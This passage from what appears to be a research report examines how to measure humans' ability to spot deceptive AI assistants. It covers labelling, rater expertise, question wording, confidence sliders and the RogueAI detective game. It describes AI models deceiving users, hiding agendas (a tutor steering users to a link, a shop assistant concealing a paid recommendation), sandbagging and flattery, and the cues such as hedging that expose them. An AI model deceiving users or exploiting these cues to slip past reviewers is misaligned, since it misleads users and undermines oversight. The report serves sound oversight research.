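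About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. If its corrections were right, a perfect rater would have scored only about 75% against the original labels, and 46% on cases in which a model seemed to favour its own earlier statements. One source of error was random variation in the models' answers. Adding the user's opinion to a question shifted some answers towards that opinion and others away from it, but the original rule treated every shift towards it as flattery. A model that changes one answer in 20 for no reason would produce 50 false "lies" per 1,000 questions. Asking the neutral question several times, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* did, helps to exclude these.

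There is little evidence that GPT-5's corrections were right. One of the researchers labelled ten examples of most types, and GPT-5 agreed with those labels on all ten cases of flattery, nine of deliberate underperformance, seven of misleading explanations and six involving games. Hopkins and colleagues find it "difficult to trust even our best labels". They accept that some of the lies in their transcripts may be reflexes, and that a model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role.

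So their method does not resolve the objection from Smith and colleagues. It labels only whether the model contradicted an answer it gives under neutral conditions, and even those labels need checking. They are still useful for a human baseline built from factual conversations like those in Web of Lies, but they are of little help with a tutor whose statements about gardening are all true.

### Checks before raters see the transcripts

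Even with correct labels, raters can score well by picking up differences between the two groups of transcripts that have nothing to do with deception. Research on human lies has probably had this problem. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, had people write arguments for a statement and labelled an argument deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement. In two of their three collections, they asked about belief before and after the writing, since arguing for something can change a person's mind.

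Some of the classifiers Velutharambath and colleagues tested did well on established collections of human lies but performed close to chance on these arguments. They conclude that the earlier successes probably came from unintended differences in how the data were collected. For instance, some researchers had taken honest reviews from genuine sources but commissioned the deceptive ones, so a classifier could learn where a review came from. Arguments may also contain fewer signs of lying than stories do, which would explain part of the drop. But the Hidden Agenda controls carry the same risk as the commissioned reviews because they involve a change of author.

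Hopkins and colleagues trained models to detect lies in AI transcripts. The models' AUROC (the chance that a random lie gets a higher suspicion score than a random truth) rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types. The models seemed to have learned features of each setting, such as a denial of ability, rather than anything common to all lies.

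The best protection is to produce deceptive and control transcripts in the same way. They should cover the same topics at similar lengths, the same model should write the assistant's side, and the users should be either all real or all simulated. For Hidden Agenda, that would mean running the original tutor model without its secret instructions, with new users, and making sure it sometimes recommends a genuine link. The SHADE-Arena selection is better in this respect. Xu and colleagues took up to four deceptive transcripts and two controls from each task and rotated among the models playing the agent, which limits how much a rater can infer from the task or the writing style.

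A builder can check for remaining differences by training a simple classifier on the surface features of some transcripts, such as the number of words, turns, links and spelling mistakes, and testing it on the rest. About two-thirds of the transcripts in these collections are deceptive, so labeling every transcript "deceptive" would be right 64% to 67% of the time. The classifier has to beat that figure to show that surface features predict the labels. With 100 transcripts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so only a large advantage would be clear.

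Another useful check is to run the classifier on the user's messages alone. If it succeeds, a rater could score well without reading anything the assistant wrote. Xu and colleagues don't describe this test, but it would be easy to run on their transcripts and would show how seriously to take the doubt about Hidden Agenda.

Labels need a separate check by people who don't know the original labels. For *SWE-DeceptionBench*, two researchers independently labelled 50 responses for active deception and 50 for "passive" deception, in which a model helps with someone else's deceptive aim. Before settling their differences, they agreed on 92% of the active set and 90% of the passive set. This method would suit the SHADE-Arena controls, because two people could read all 35 and record whether each agent made an attempt, or answer "unclear".

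These reviewers should see everything, including the secret instructions and the record of what the agent did. If they saw only what the raters see, the human baseline would measure how much two groups of readers agree. Velutharambath and colleagues note that people's tendency to believe what they read makes them unreliable annotators of deception, so labels have to rest on the author's disclosure or outside evidence. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, particularly if neither can see a file that would have changed their minds.

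The builder must also decide whether raters see the model's written reasoning. If a tutor writes "I need her to click this without getting suspicious" in its reasoning, the deception is obvious, so Xu and colleagues removed such text. Their scores apply to reviewers who see only the visible conversation, and would understate how well reviewers could detect deception at a company that keeps the reasoning and lets them read it.

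Showing raters the model's reasoning can also change which label is right. Under Asad and colleagues' rules, a model that considers misleading the user but decides against it has not been deceptive. A rater who reads those thoughts might reasonably call them suspicious, so raters would need to be told whether to judge the thoughts or the answer. Cai and colleagues had their specialists label thoughts and answers separately.

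Hiding the reasoning can also leave a transcript with no sign of deception, as with the claim about the glued-in battery. Before the study begins, someone with the full record can mark the passage in each deceptive transcript that a careful reader could use to detect the deception, and note whether doing so requires outside knowledge. Transcripts with no such passage belong in a separate group, because raters can only guess at them, and pooling them with the others would make people seem worse at reading evidence than they are.

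## Choosing raters: lay people, trained reviewers and experts

A clue in a transcript only helps a reader who recognises it. If an assistant misled a user about removing a laptop's battery, a laptop technician would know straight away that it comes out with four screws, while most other people would believe the assistant or have to look it up. The score on a set of transcripts therefore depends on who reads them, and people with quite different skills could count as experts.

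Knowledge of the conversation's subject should help raters most when the lie is a factual claim, because the claim may be the only sign of deception and may be worded just like a true one. A pharmacist can spot a false claim that two drugs are safe to take together without knowing anything about AI. Other readers could look it up, but only if something first made them doubt it. The pharmacist has no advantage when a tutor asks for a researcher's email address. A pharmacist also can't tell from a false claim alone whether the assistant lied or made a mistake.

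Knowledge of AI deception should help raters more when they judge what assistants do than when they judge what assistants say. Xu and colleagues found that their raters missed suspicious links and wrong amounts buried in routine operations. Someone who has read many records of AI agents' actions knows to check where a link leads and to compare each payment with the instructions.

Police officers, judges and others whose jobs involve detecting lies may quickly notice an evasive answer or a story that changes. But they learned to do this by dealing with people, often face to face and with the chance to ask questions, whereas someone reading a transcript can't question the assistant.

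### Professional lie catchers

Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts and non-experts judged the same statements. They defined experts as people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. The experts were no more accurate than the non-experts. The difference was 0.025 standard deviations in the non-experts' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.105 in their favour to 0.055 in the experts' favour, so any real advantage for the experts must be tiny.

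In the wider literature, where experts and non-experts mostly judged different statements, experts averaged 54.5% accuracy and non-experts 53.3%. Most of that gap disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Experts were somewhat more suspicious, judging 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for non-experts. This difference was smaller and not statistically significant when both groups judged the same statements.

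Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 16,537 participants in 108 studies, many of which probably overlap with Bond and DePaulo's. They also found no significant relation between accuracy and a judge's age, education, experience or confidence. Experience may still make people think they detect lies better. In *Strong, but Wrong*, a survey of police officers and students, officers with longer service rated their own lie detection more highly (a correlation of .21). Researchers therefore have little reason to expect better answers from raters chosen for seniority or confidence.

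These results are weaker evidence about professionals who have records to check, because the judges in the experiments had to decide on the spot. An auditor who can't tell when someone on video is lying may still be good at comparing an AI agent's payments with its instructions. None of those 19 studies tested that kind of task.

### Agreement among specialists

In this research, specialists in AI deception usually provide the labels that are treated as correct. For *SWE-DeceptionBench*, two researchers did the labelling and a third settled their disagreements. Cai and colleagues had two specialists label 600 responses from DeepSeek-R1, in scenarios where an assistant might, for instance, have an incentive to play down side effects. The specialists' agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for the responses and 0.87 for the thoughts that the model wrote out beforehand.

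That is high agreement, but the specialists could see the model's thoughts, which Xu and colleagues withheld from their raters. Nobody could measure the specialists' accuracy either, because they discussed their remaining disagreements and their consensus became the label.

Training alone doesn't guarantee such agreement. In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) trained five students to recognise manipulation, gave them a manual, and had them judge 220 dialogues from *Survivor*, a television contest in which players scheme against each other. Their agreement was only 0.43 on a version of kappa for several raters. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that readers can't see what the *Survivor* contestants were thinking.

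Raters can agree perfectly and still be inaccurate. Suppose two specialists in AI deception read ten conversations about laptop batteries, five of them deceptive, without access to the manuals. Both flag the two assistants that push hardest for a repair and clear the other eight, but only one of the two flagged assistants is lying. The specialists agree on all ten conversations, yet each catches one lie, misses four and makes one false accusation, and so is right about only five of the ten.

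Suppose a technician who knows the laptops joins the specialists and gets all ten right. The technician agrees with each specialist only half the time, and a majority vote overrules the technician on all five of the specialists' mistakes. Asad and colleagues make the same point in comparing AI judges, writing that "Agreement between judges is not accuracy".

Low agreement is more informative, because when two raters give different yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong. This sets an upper limit:

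average accuracy ≤ (1 + agreement) ÷ 2

Two raters who agree 60% of the time can't average more than 80%, assuming that every item has a right answer.

Subject experts can fall to that level. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recruited five political scientists with doctorates to classify texts on their own topics, climate security or fiscal policy. For each topic, the researchers chose the ten texts on which 13 AI models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Three doctoral students and paid online workers classified the same texts using the same written rules. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same answer.

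| Group | Texts on which AI models agreed most | Texts on which AI models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Online workers | 60% | 66% |

On the disputed texts, the experts disagreed with one another as much as the students did, which suggests that the texts or the rules caused the difficulty and that knowing the subject did little to resolve it. The online workers disagreed even about the clear texts, so inattention or misunderstanding is a more likely explanation for their disagreement. Each column covers only 20 texts, and the task did not involve deception. It also had no true labels, so the experts may have been more accurate than the students without agreeing more.

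Clearer rules seemed to help. On another of the classification tasks, the doctoral students rewrote the rules with explicit guidance for mixed cases, and their agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This may be partly because they wrote the rules themselves and saw the same texts twice. Still, a researcher who plans to hire experts to judge "suspicious" behaviour should first make sure they agree on what the word means.

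Paid online workers can also do much better than Nakamura and colleagues' group. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six German speakers recruited through Prolific and retained after a qualification stage labelled TikTok content for hate speech. An expert who couldn't see their answers agreed with the majority on 88% of 120 items, and on 96% of those where the workers were unanimous. Screened lay raters may be a good substitute for experts when the judgement needs no specialist knowledge.

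### Comparing lay and expert raters directly

No published study seems to have given lay and expert raters the same AI transcripts with known labels for deception, though a recent or obscure one may exist. The nearest comparison involves telling AI-written articles from human ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine freelancers the same 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o.

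Four of the freelancers didn't use language models, or didn't use them for writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, which is hardly better than guessing. They still felt confident in their answers (4.0 on a five-point scale). The other five, whom the researchers call experts, often used language models in writing or editing work. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI.

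After finding one excellent detector among their first five recruits, the researchers recruited four more people with a similar background. All four did about as well, which is fair evidence that the background matters, although nine people is a very small sample. None of them received training or feedback during the study. However, one expert identified 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, and none when the researchers instructed o1-pro to disguise its style.

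It is uncertain how far this carries over to deception, because the experts relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, and an honest assistant overuses the same words as a deceptive one built on the same model. Regular users may have a different advantage, since they know how an assistant normally behaves and might notice when a tutor behaves differently.

A larger experiment on news articles gives some support for choosing raters with subject knowledge. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants couldn't reliably tell AI-written news from human writing, but those who reported more expertise were more accurate (a correlation of .35). Accuracy also declined after about 30 articles, which is a reason to keep sessions short, although the decline must come from the few participants who kept going, since the average was only about two articles each.

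Researchers could give the same transcripts to members of the public, doctors, lawyers and people who review AI systems for deception. Everyone would answer the same question with the same time and tools. The correct labels would come from full records of the conversations rather than from any group's opinion. Some transcripts would contain false medical or legal claims, and others would show the assistant pursuing a hidden aim that a reader could notice without special knowledge.

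Doctors and lawyers would each read both the medical and the legal transcripts. If subject knowledge improves detection, doctors should do better than lawyers on the medical transcripts and worse on the legal ones. If both groups beat the public by the same margin on both sets, general education or greater care would be a better explanation. Another group of lay readers could receive a sheet of relevant facts with each transcript. If they did as well as the doctors, a company could give its reviewers the facts instead of hiring doctors.

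The main constraint on using experts would be their time. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of deception over long tasks, one expert needed three hours to review a single 16-round interaction, or about 11 minutes a round. At that pace, each expert would need 300 hours to review 100 such transcripts. Xu and colleagues' raters had about three and a half minutes per item, and experts working that quickly might lose much of their advantage.

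### How experienced the 420 raters were

Xu and colleagues' raters could not simply serve as the lay group in such a comparison. The researchers call them "naïve humans", but recruited them from a pool they describe as experienced in evaluating, testing and aligning AI models.

These raters were used to evaluating AI and had passed a fact-checking test, so their scores may not represent the public's. Their experience also makes their low score on SHADE-Arena more worrying, because even they could not reliably judge those agents. But rating chatbot answers for quality gives little practice in looking for a concealed aim, so the scores also don't show what trained deception reviewers could do.

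### Training, practice and pay

Training makes people moderately better at detecting human lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained judges. Training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained judge ahead of about 63% of untrained ones. Accuracy improved by 0.42 standard deviations on lies but only 0.06 on truths. Since accuracy on truths didn't fall, the trained judges had not simply become more suspicious of everyone. Training worked better when it dealt with what people said.

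*Why do lie-catchers fail?* concludes that making liars and truth tellers behave more differently would help more than teaching people the signs of lying. Interviewers can try to do that with their questions. Someone reviewing a finished transcript can't, but can learn a routine, such as opening every source the assistant cites or checking every amount against the instructions. Such a routine would address the mistakes that Xu and colleagues observed, but it hasn't been tested on their transcripts.

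Practice with feedback is promising because few people learn whether they judged an AI transcript correctly. Xu and colleagues describe no training or feedback, and each rater saw only about three transcripts. In a practice round, raters would learn the right answer after each transcript and see the passage that revealed any deception. The practice transcripts should come from a different collection than the scored ones. Otherwise raters may learn the quirks of one collection, as Hopkins and colleagues' trained lie detectors seem to have done, and they would learn the wrong cues from any mislabeled transcript.

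Pay can affect both effort and answers. Xu and colleagues paid a flat hourly rate, so a careful rater earned no more than a careless one. A bonus for correct answers might encourage care, but two-thirds of their transcripts were deceptive. If each correct answer earned the same amount, a rater who called every transcript suspicious would collect about two-thirds of the maximum bonus. If the bonus instead depended on the average of accuracy on deceptive transcripts and accuracy on controls, that rater would score 50%, the same as someone guessing at random.

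### Raters who use AI

Bonuses might also tempt raters to ask a chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured how often Prolific workers do this by matching their donated ChatGPT histories with their work records. The 408 workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had made 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of these, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks and among heavier ChatGPT users.

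The 1% is an average over many kinds of study, and the researchers could not see the use of other chatbots. Reading long transcripts is slow work, and people experienced in AI evaluation may use chatbots more than most, so the share could be higher in a study of deception. The effect on a human baseline depends on how much better the chatbot is. Suppose people working alone are right 55% of the time and a chatbot is right 85% of the time. If raters copy the chatbot's answer for a share *s* of the transcripts, then

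measured accuracy = (1 − *s*) × 55% + *s* × 85%

With 1% copying, the score rises to 55.3%, which hardly matters. With 10% it rises to 58%, and with 80% it reaches 79% and mostly measures the chatbot. Both higher shares are realistic for some platforms. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

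A few people do most of the copying. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. One such person would hardly affect a study in which hundreds of raters judge three transcripts each, but would supply a fifth of the answers if five experts each judged every transcript.

Researchers can't rely on the platform to catch workers who use AI. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only free text, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. In all 60 decided cases where the instructions had clearly banned AI, the workers still got paid. Xu and Malkin tried countermeasures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

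Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, but this is of little use when raters only click "yes" or "no". A short typed reason for each verdict would give researchers something to check. Russell and colleagues asked for a paragraph of explanation with every judgement, partly to make sure people read the articles. Researchers could also have one group work without AI and let a second group use it openly, recording what the second group asks it.

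### What to report about the raters

In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably. They provide a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, recommends reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and the resources they could use.

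Many researchers leave such details out. According to *HumanVQA* (2026), 49 of 101 reports on tests of AI image understanding included a human baseline, but only one of them stated a time limit. Xu and colleagues do much better, reporting how many raters they used, where the raters came from, how they were screened, their pay, the time limits and the permitted tools. In describing the data collection, however, they don't report how much the raters knew about the subjects they judged or how many of them consulted AI.

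Anyone reporting a baseline for detecting deception should also define "expert" and state what training, feedback or bonus the raters received. For example, a hospital can judge whether a result applies to its own reviewers if it reads that "five pharmacists with no training in AI review, working without web access, caught 80% of the false claims about medicines". It can't judge this from "experts caught 80% of the deceptive transcripts", because "experts" could mean almost anyone.

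## Asking the question: yes or no, forced choice and confidence

Two pharmacists who read the same transcript can give different answers if one takes "suspicious" to mean "false" and the other takes it to mean "pushy". So the score depends on the wording of the question and the answer format as well as on the raters.

### Choosing the words

Suppose a user asks the laptop shop's assistant how to change a battery. It replies, "Undo the four screws on the base and lift the battery out. The GripPro screwdriver we sell fits them well." All of this is true, but the screwdriver's maker pays the shop, and the shop has secretly told the assistant to recommend the tool in every conversation and never mention the payment. Whether someone reading the transcript should judge the assistant deceptive depends on what the researchers ask.

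| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Is the assistant's behaviour suspicious? | Unclear, since shops often recommend what they sell |
| Is the response deceptive? | Yes if leaving out the payment counts as deceiving, otherwise no |
| Is the assistant trying to make the user believe something false? | No, the advice is accurate and the screwdriver fits |
| Does the assistant have an aim it hides from the user? | Yes |

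Xu and colleagues chose the word "suspicious", which covers a scheming tutor, a liar and a saboteur without telling raters which one to look for. Someone reviewing real logs wouldn't know either. But the word describes how the evidence looks to a reader rather than what the assistant did. A rater can reasonably suspect an honest assistant that pushes an unfamiliar link, or see nothing odd in the screwdriver advice, and be marked wrong in both cases.

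Raters need a definition of "deceptive". Asad and colleagues told their student raters that a response is deceptive if it leaves the reader with a misleading or incorrect impression, even if every statement in it is true. They also told them not to infer intent, and reminded them that an incorrect response isn't necessarily deceptive. These instructions are hard to follow together. If an assistant mistakenly says a battery is glued in, it leaves an incorrect impression, and a rater who ignores intent has little basis for calling that a mistake rather than a deception. The student raters could at least look for clues in the model's written reasoning.

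Even specialists with a shared definition sometimes disagree. The two who labelled responses for Cai and colleagues looked for invented facts, concealed risks and vague framing in every scenario. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.93 on scenarios about the economy but only 0.55 on scenarios about education, where they disagreed about more than one response in five.

The other two wordings are more precise, and each suits a particular kind of label. Asking whether the assistant is trying to make the user believe something false would suit Web of Lies, where dishonest assistants defended wrong answers. Asking about a hidden aim would suit Hidden Agenda and SHADE-Arena. However, raters learn what to look for from a precise question, so their score would apply to reviewers who already know what kind of deception to expect.

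Both precise wordings also require raters to judge intent, and people who talked to a misleading assistant could not tell whether it had made a mistake or been instructed to mislead them. A researcher could get around this by first asking raters whether anything was wrong with the assistant's behaviour, then asking those who answered yes to choose between a mistake, a deliberate falsehood, a hidden aim and flattery. The first answer shows whether a rater would have flagged the conversation, and the second shows whether the rater understood the problem.

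Raters may do better still if the question doesn't mention deception. Street and Richardson (2015), in *The Focal Account*, describe experiments in which people judged, for example, whether a speaker seemed tense. These judgements reflected the speaker's truthfulness better than direct judgements about lying did. Street and Richardson think the reason may be that a direct question leads people to attend to many behaviours at once, most of them uninformative. This is simpler than the common explanation that people sense lies unconsciously.

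Telling people to focus on a single clue can also help. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023) reports nine studies in which people performed at chance when they judged statements intuitively, but could tell lies from truths when they relied only on how detailed the statements were. The gains were modest. According to *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, people in one of the studies were right 58.9% of the time using detail alone and 54.3% using four clues. In another, which added an explicit decision rule, the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%.

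For an AI tutor, a comparable question might be "Does the tutor keep returning to the same request?" Detail is unlikely to distinguish an assistant's false answers from its true ones. A question that contains a good tip measures how well people do with that tip, so a baseline for unaided readers is still needed.

### Yes or no, ratings and pairs

A yes-or-no question resembles a reviewer's decision about whether to report a conversation, and it gives hit rates and false-alarm rates directly. Its main weakness is that raters differ in how much evidence they want before answering yes, so two equally perceptive people can produce quite different rates.

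Asad and colleagues added a third option, "Unclear", and left those answers out of their analysis. Offering this option can change the other answers. In *Are you hiding something from me?*, people who could say they were unsure were more inclined to believe speakers than people who had to choose, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Leaving out the unclear answers also removes many of the hardest transcripts, so the reported accuracy will be higher than a reviewer could achieve on the whole set.

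Rating scales distinguish mild doubt from strong doubt. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, readers of interview transcripts gave both a lie-or-truth verdict and a rating from 1 ("definitely lying") to 7 ("definitely telling the truth"). *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* cautions that ratings alone can show that people rated lies and truths differently, but not how many of each they classified correctly. To calculate accuracy from ratings, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, preferably before seeing the data.

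A rating of suspicion can also mix up likelihood and seriousness. A rater who chooses the middle of the scale may be sure of a trivial lie or may half suspect a dangerous one. The AI auditor in *LH-Deception* records whether a step was deceptive and separately grades its severity from 0 to 4. Human raters could also make these two judgments separately.

In a forced choice, the rater sees two assistants and must say which one is deceptive. Each rater accuses exactly one assistant per pair, so a general readiness to accuse can't affect the result. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) shows that recorded conversations can supply the pairs. In each of its 557 pairs, AI judges have to tell a human speaker from an AI speaker. For deception, a researcher could pair an honest tutor with a deceptive one teaching the same subject. A rater might then notice that only one of them kept recommending a link.

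In a forced choice, people can compare two assistants, which helps considerably, and they know that one of them is deceptive. Someone reviewing a single log has neither advantage. The same skill usually produces a higher percentage in a forced choice than in a yes-or-no test, so researchers have to convert the scores before comparing them. Forced choice is a good way to find out whether people can perceive any difference at all, but a less useful way to estimate how many deceptive assistants a reviewer would catch.

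### Recording when suspicion arose

A single verdict on a whole conversation doesn't show when the rater became suspicious. A rater who notices the problem only after an AI tutor has got the user to click a link still scores a hit, but a reviewer watching live who noticed at the same point would be too late to prevent the click.

Researchers can ask people after a conversation how long detection took. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people took part in calls with an AI agent without being told it was an AI, and then reported how long they had taken to realise. Their answers ranged from less than ten seconds to not at all. But the researchers had told them it was an AI before asking, and people who know the answer may remember guessing it sooner than they did.

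A more reliable method is to reveal the transcript one turn at a time and record how suspicious the rater is after each one. *WOLF* (2025) does something similar with AI models playing Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Average suspicion of the deceivers rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of the honest players stayed around 45%. In the first two rounds, the difference between the two groups was too small to be clear. Human readers might also need several turns to notice deception, and Xu and colleagues suggest asking them "does this section seem suspicious?" at each step.

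The drawback is that every extra question is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose raters wrongly flag 5% of an honest assistant's turns, independently of each other. The share of honest ten-turn conversations with at least one flag is then

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Repeated questions may also make raters more suspicious. One solution is to score only a final verdict on the whole conversation, and use the turns the rater marked to interpret it. For example, if a rater flags a harmless greeting in the second turn but the dangerous link appears in the ninth, a correct verdict was probably luck.

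### What the confidence slider means

Between its end labels, "Completely unsure" at 0 and "Completely certain" at 100, Xu and colleagues' slider had a third, "Somewhat confident" at 50. With only two possible answers, someone who is completely unsure still has a 50% chance of being right. A slider value of 0 therefore means a coin toss rather than a probability of zero. If 100 means certainty and the scale is even in between, then

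chance of being right = 50% + (slider value ÷ 2)

and "Somewhat confident" means 75%. Jones and colleagues made an equivalent assumption when they needed to know how often participants would change their answers by chance. They used (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. That gives one half for someone with no confidence and zero for someone with complete confidence.

The yes-or-no answer and the slider can be combined into one suspicion score, from 0 (certainly honest) to 100 (certainly deceptive):

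after "yes": suspicion = 50 + (slider value ÷ 2)

after "no": suspicion = 50 − (slider value ÷ 2)

| Answer | Slider | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Yes | 20 | 60 |
| Yes | 0 | 50 |
| No | 0 | 50 |
| No | 20 | 40 |
| No | 100 | 0 |

An easy mistake is to read the confidence slider as the probability that the rater's answer is correct. A "yes" at 20 would then mean a 20% chance of deception, and a "no" at 20 would mean an 80% chance, so a rater who hesitantly accused the assistant would get a lower suspicion score than one who hesitantly cleared it.

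The conversion only works if raters understood the slider in the same way. Some may have taken it as a percentage chance of being right and put it at 50 when guessing. The label "Somewhat confident" should discourage that, but people are used to reading scales from 0 to 100 as percentages. The exact formula matters little for AUROC, which only requires ranking transcripts by suspicion, but much more for calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy.

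Xu and colleagues fitted a curve from slider values to how often people were right, so they didn't have to assume an even scale. But they seem to have used a single curve for all kinds of question. A rater who is completely unsure has a 50% chance of being right about a transcript, 25% with a four-option science question and almost none with an open question. Only 122 of the 634 items used for the curve were transcripts, so the curve probably understates how often unsure raters were right about them. A separate curve for transcripts would be fairer, though rather rough with so few items.

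Researchers could instead ask, "What is the chance that this assistant was deceiving the user?" This gives a suspicion score without conversion, and a company could decide later whether to investigate every transcript rated above 30% or only those above 80%. But the answer depends heavily on how common the rater thinks deception is. After noticing the same small oddity, a rater who thinks deception is rare might answer 5%, while one who expects half the transcripts to be deceptive might answer 60%. Telling raters the true share of deceptive transcripts would reduce the problem, though reviewers of real conversations seldom know it.

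A confidence rating is also different from a probability. In the survey reported in *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents assessing one short medical case gave an average probability of 14% to 17%, depending on the scale they used. Their average confidence was between 86 and 89. They were sure that something was unlikely, so a researcher who treated their confidence as a probability would have wrongly concluded that they thought it was likely.

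A single two-sided slider avoids some of this confusion. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, participants recorded their verdict and their certainty together by moving a slider between −50 (deceptive) and +50 (truthful). But the slider started at 0, so a participant who was still undecided after thinking hard looked the same as one who never touched it. Small differences on such a slider also mean little. As an attention check, the researchers asked people to set it to −20 and 33, and 66 of the 493 people failed even though the researchers allowed an error of two points because some had reported that the slider shifted slightly.

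The number of steps on the scale probably matters less than its labels. *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship* found that, in memory tests, confidence was related to accuracy in much the same way on scales of 4, 5, 20 and 100 points. *The relationship between confidence and accuracy* found that adding numbers to verbal labels made no difference either. If this also holds for transcripts, Shi and colleagues lost little by replacing the slider with a five-point scale.

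A label that refers to being right would help more. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* gives the example "75% confident I'm right", which researchers can check against the results. For a yes-or-no question, the scale would run from 50% ("I'm guessing") to 100% ("I'm certain"), so participants wouldn't have to work out what 0 means.

### RogueAI: choosing between two suspects

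Forced choice has had one large public trial with deceptive assistants. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game against two AI suspects, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Players could ask each suspect up to four questions, and neither suspect saw the other's conversation. Players knew that exactly one suspect had permission to lie, and at the end they chose which one to shut off. The liar could tell the truth whenever that was more convincing, so no single trick question could expose it.

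Of 467 sessions, 415 ended in a verdict, and players were right in 235 of those, or 56.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so players probably did a little better than guessing. The interval may be slightly too narrow because people could play the game more than once.

Results varied between the three stories. The story is known for only 322 of the sessions. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

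| Story | Sessions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends an insulting message from a festival's email account | 147 | 88 (59.9%) |
| Someone uses a university's bank passwords to buy computer equipment | 83 | 46 (55.4%) |
| A villain disguised as a superhero steals research data | 92 | 43 (46.7%) |
| Story not identified | 93 | 58 (62.4%) |

Candussio and colleagues attribute the low score on the superhero story to the liar's false identity, which was harder to catch by checking facts. This explanation is plausible, but chance could also explain the differences between the three stories (p = 0.14).

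Asking more questions didn't seem to help. Players asked 5.5 questions on average, and in the 163 sessions where they used all eight, they were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the overall figure. Accuracy was highest with six questions, but only 36 sessions had that number. We can't tell from these figures whether asking more questions helps, because players decided when to stop. Players who spotted something early may have stopped, while those who were still puzzled may have used all their questions. A fair test would assign the number of questions at random.

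The players' tactics didn't make much difference either. In about 65% of sessions, they asked both suspects nearly the same questions. This is a sensible way to compare suspects, but it was hardly more common when players were right than when they were wrong. Players who made a direct accusation were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest, though this gap, too, could be due to chance. If it is real, accusations may have let the liar give a convincing denial, or players may have made them when they had no better evidence.

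Yet the answers contained clues. The liar replied with questions three times as often as the truthful suspect. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful suspect. Its answers were also slightly shorter, averaging 71 words rather than 75. Candussio and colleagues describe the pattern as brief, hedged and less helpful. They trained a simple statistical model on these features and on the use of ellipses, and it identified the liar in 75.6% of sessions. Choosing the suspect that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time.

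The 19-point gap between the players and the model overstates how badly the players did. The model had learned from hundreds of other sessions with known answers, whereas a player met the two suspects for a few minutes and got no feedback until the game ended. The pattern may also have come from the liar's instructions, which in all three stories told it to divert the conversation if the detective asked about the crime. Asking a question back is an easy way to do that. The truthful suspect had to explain anything it left out. A liar with different instructions might not hedge or ask questions at all.

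Still, people may generally pay too little attention to such signals. Asad and colleagues' raters judged how confident each response sounded. On a scale converted to ten points, the responses they called deceptive averaged 7.4 and the others 7.9, so hesitation evidently did little to make a response seem deceptive to them. Candussio and colleagues could test this by telling half of their players to watch for hedging and questions. If those players did much better than the rest, the problem would be that people don't know to look for these signs, rather than that they can't perceive them.

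The trial was also limited to three fixed stories and one model, all in Italian. The players were festival visitors of various ages whose experience with chatbots is unknown. They were interrogating suspects about a crime, which is quite different from noticing that a friendly tutor has an ulterior motive. Because the trial used a forced choice, its 56.6% isn't comparable with the yes-or-no scores from Xu and colleagues.

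### Is it harder to read than to question?

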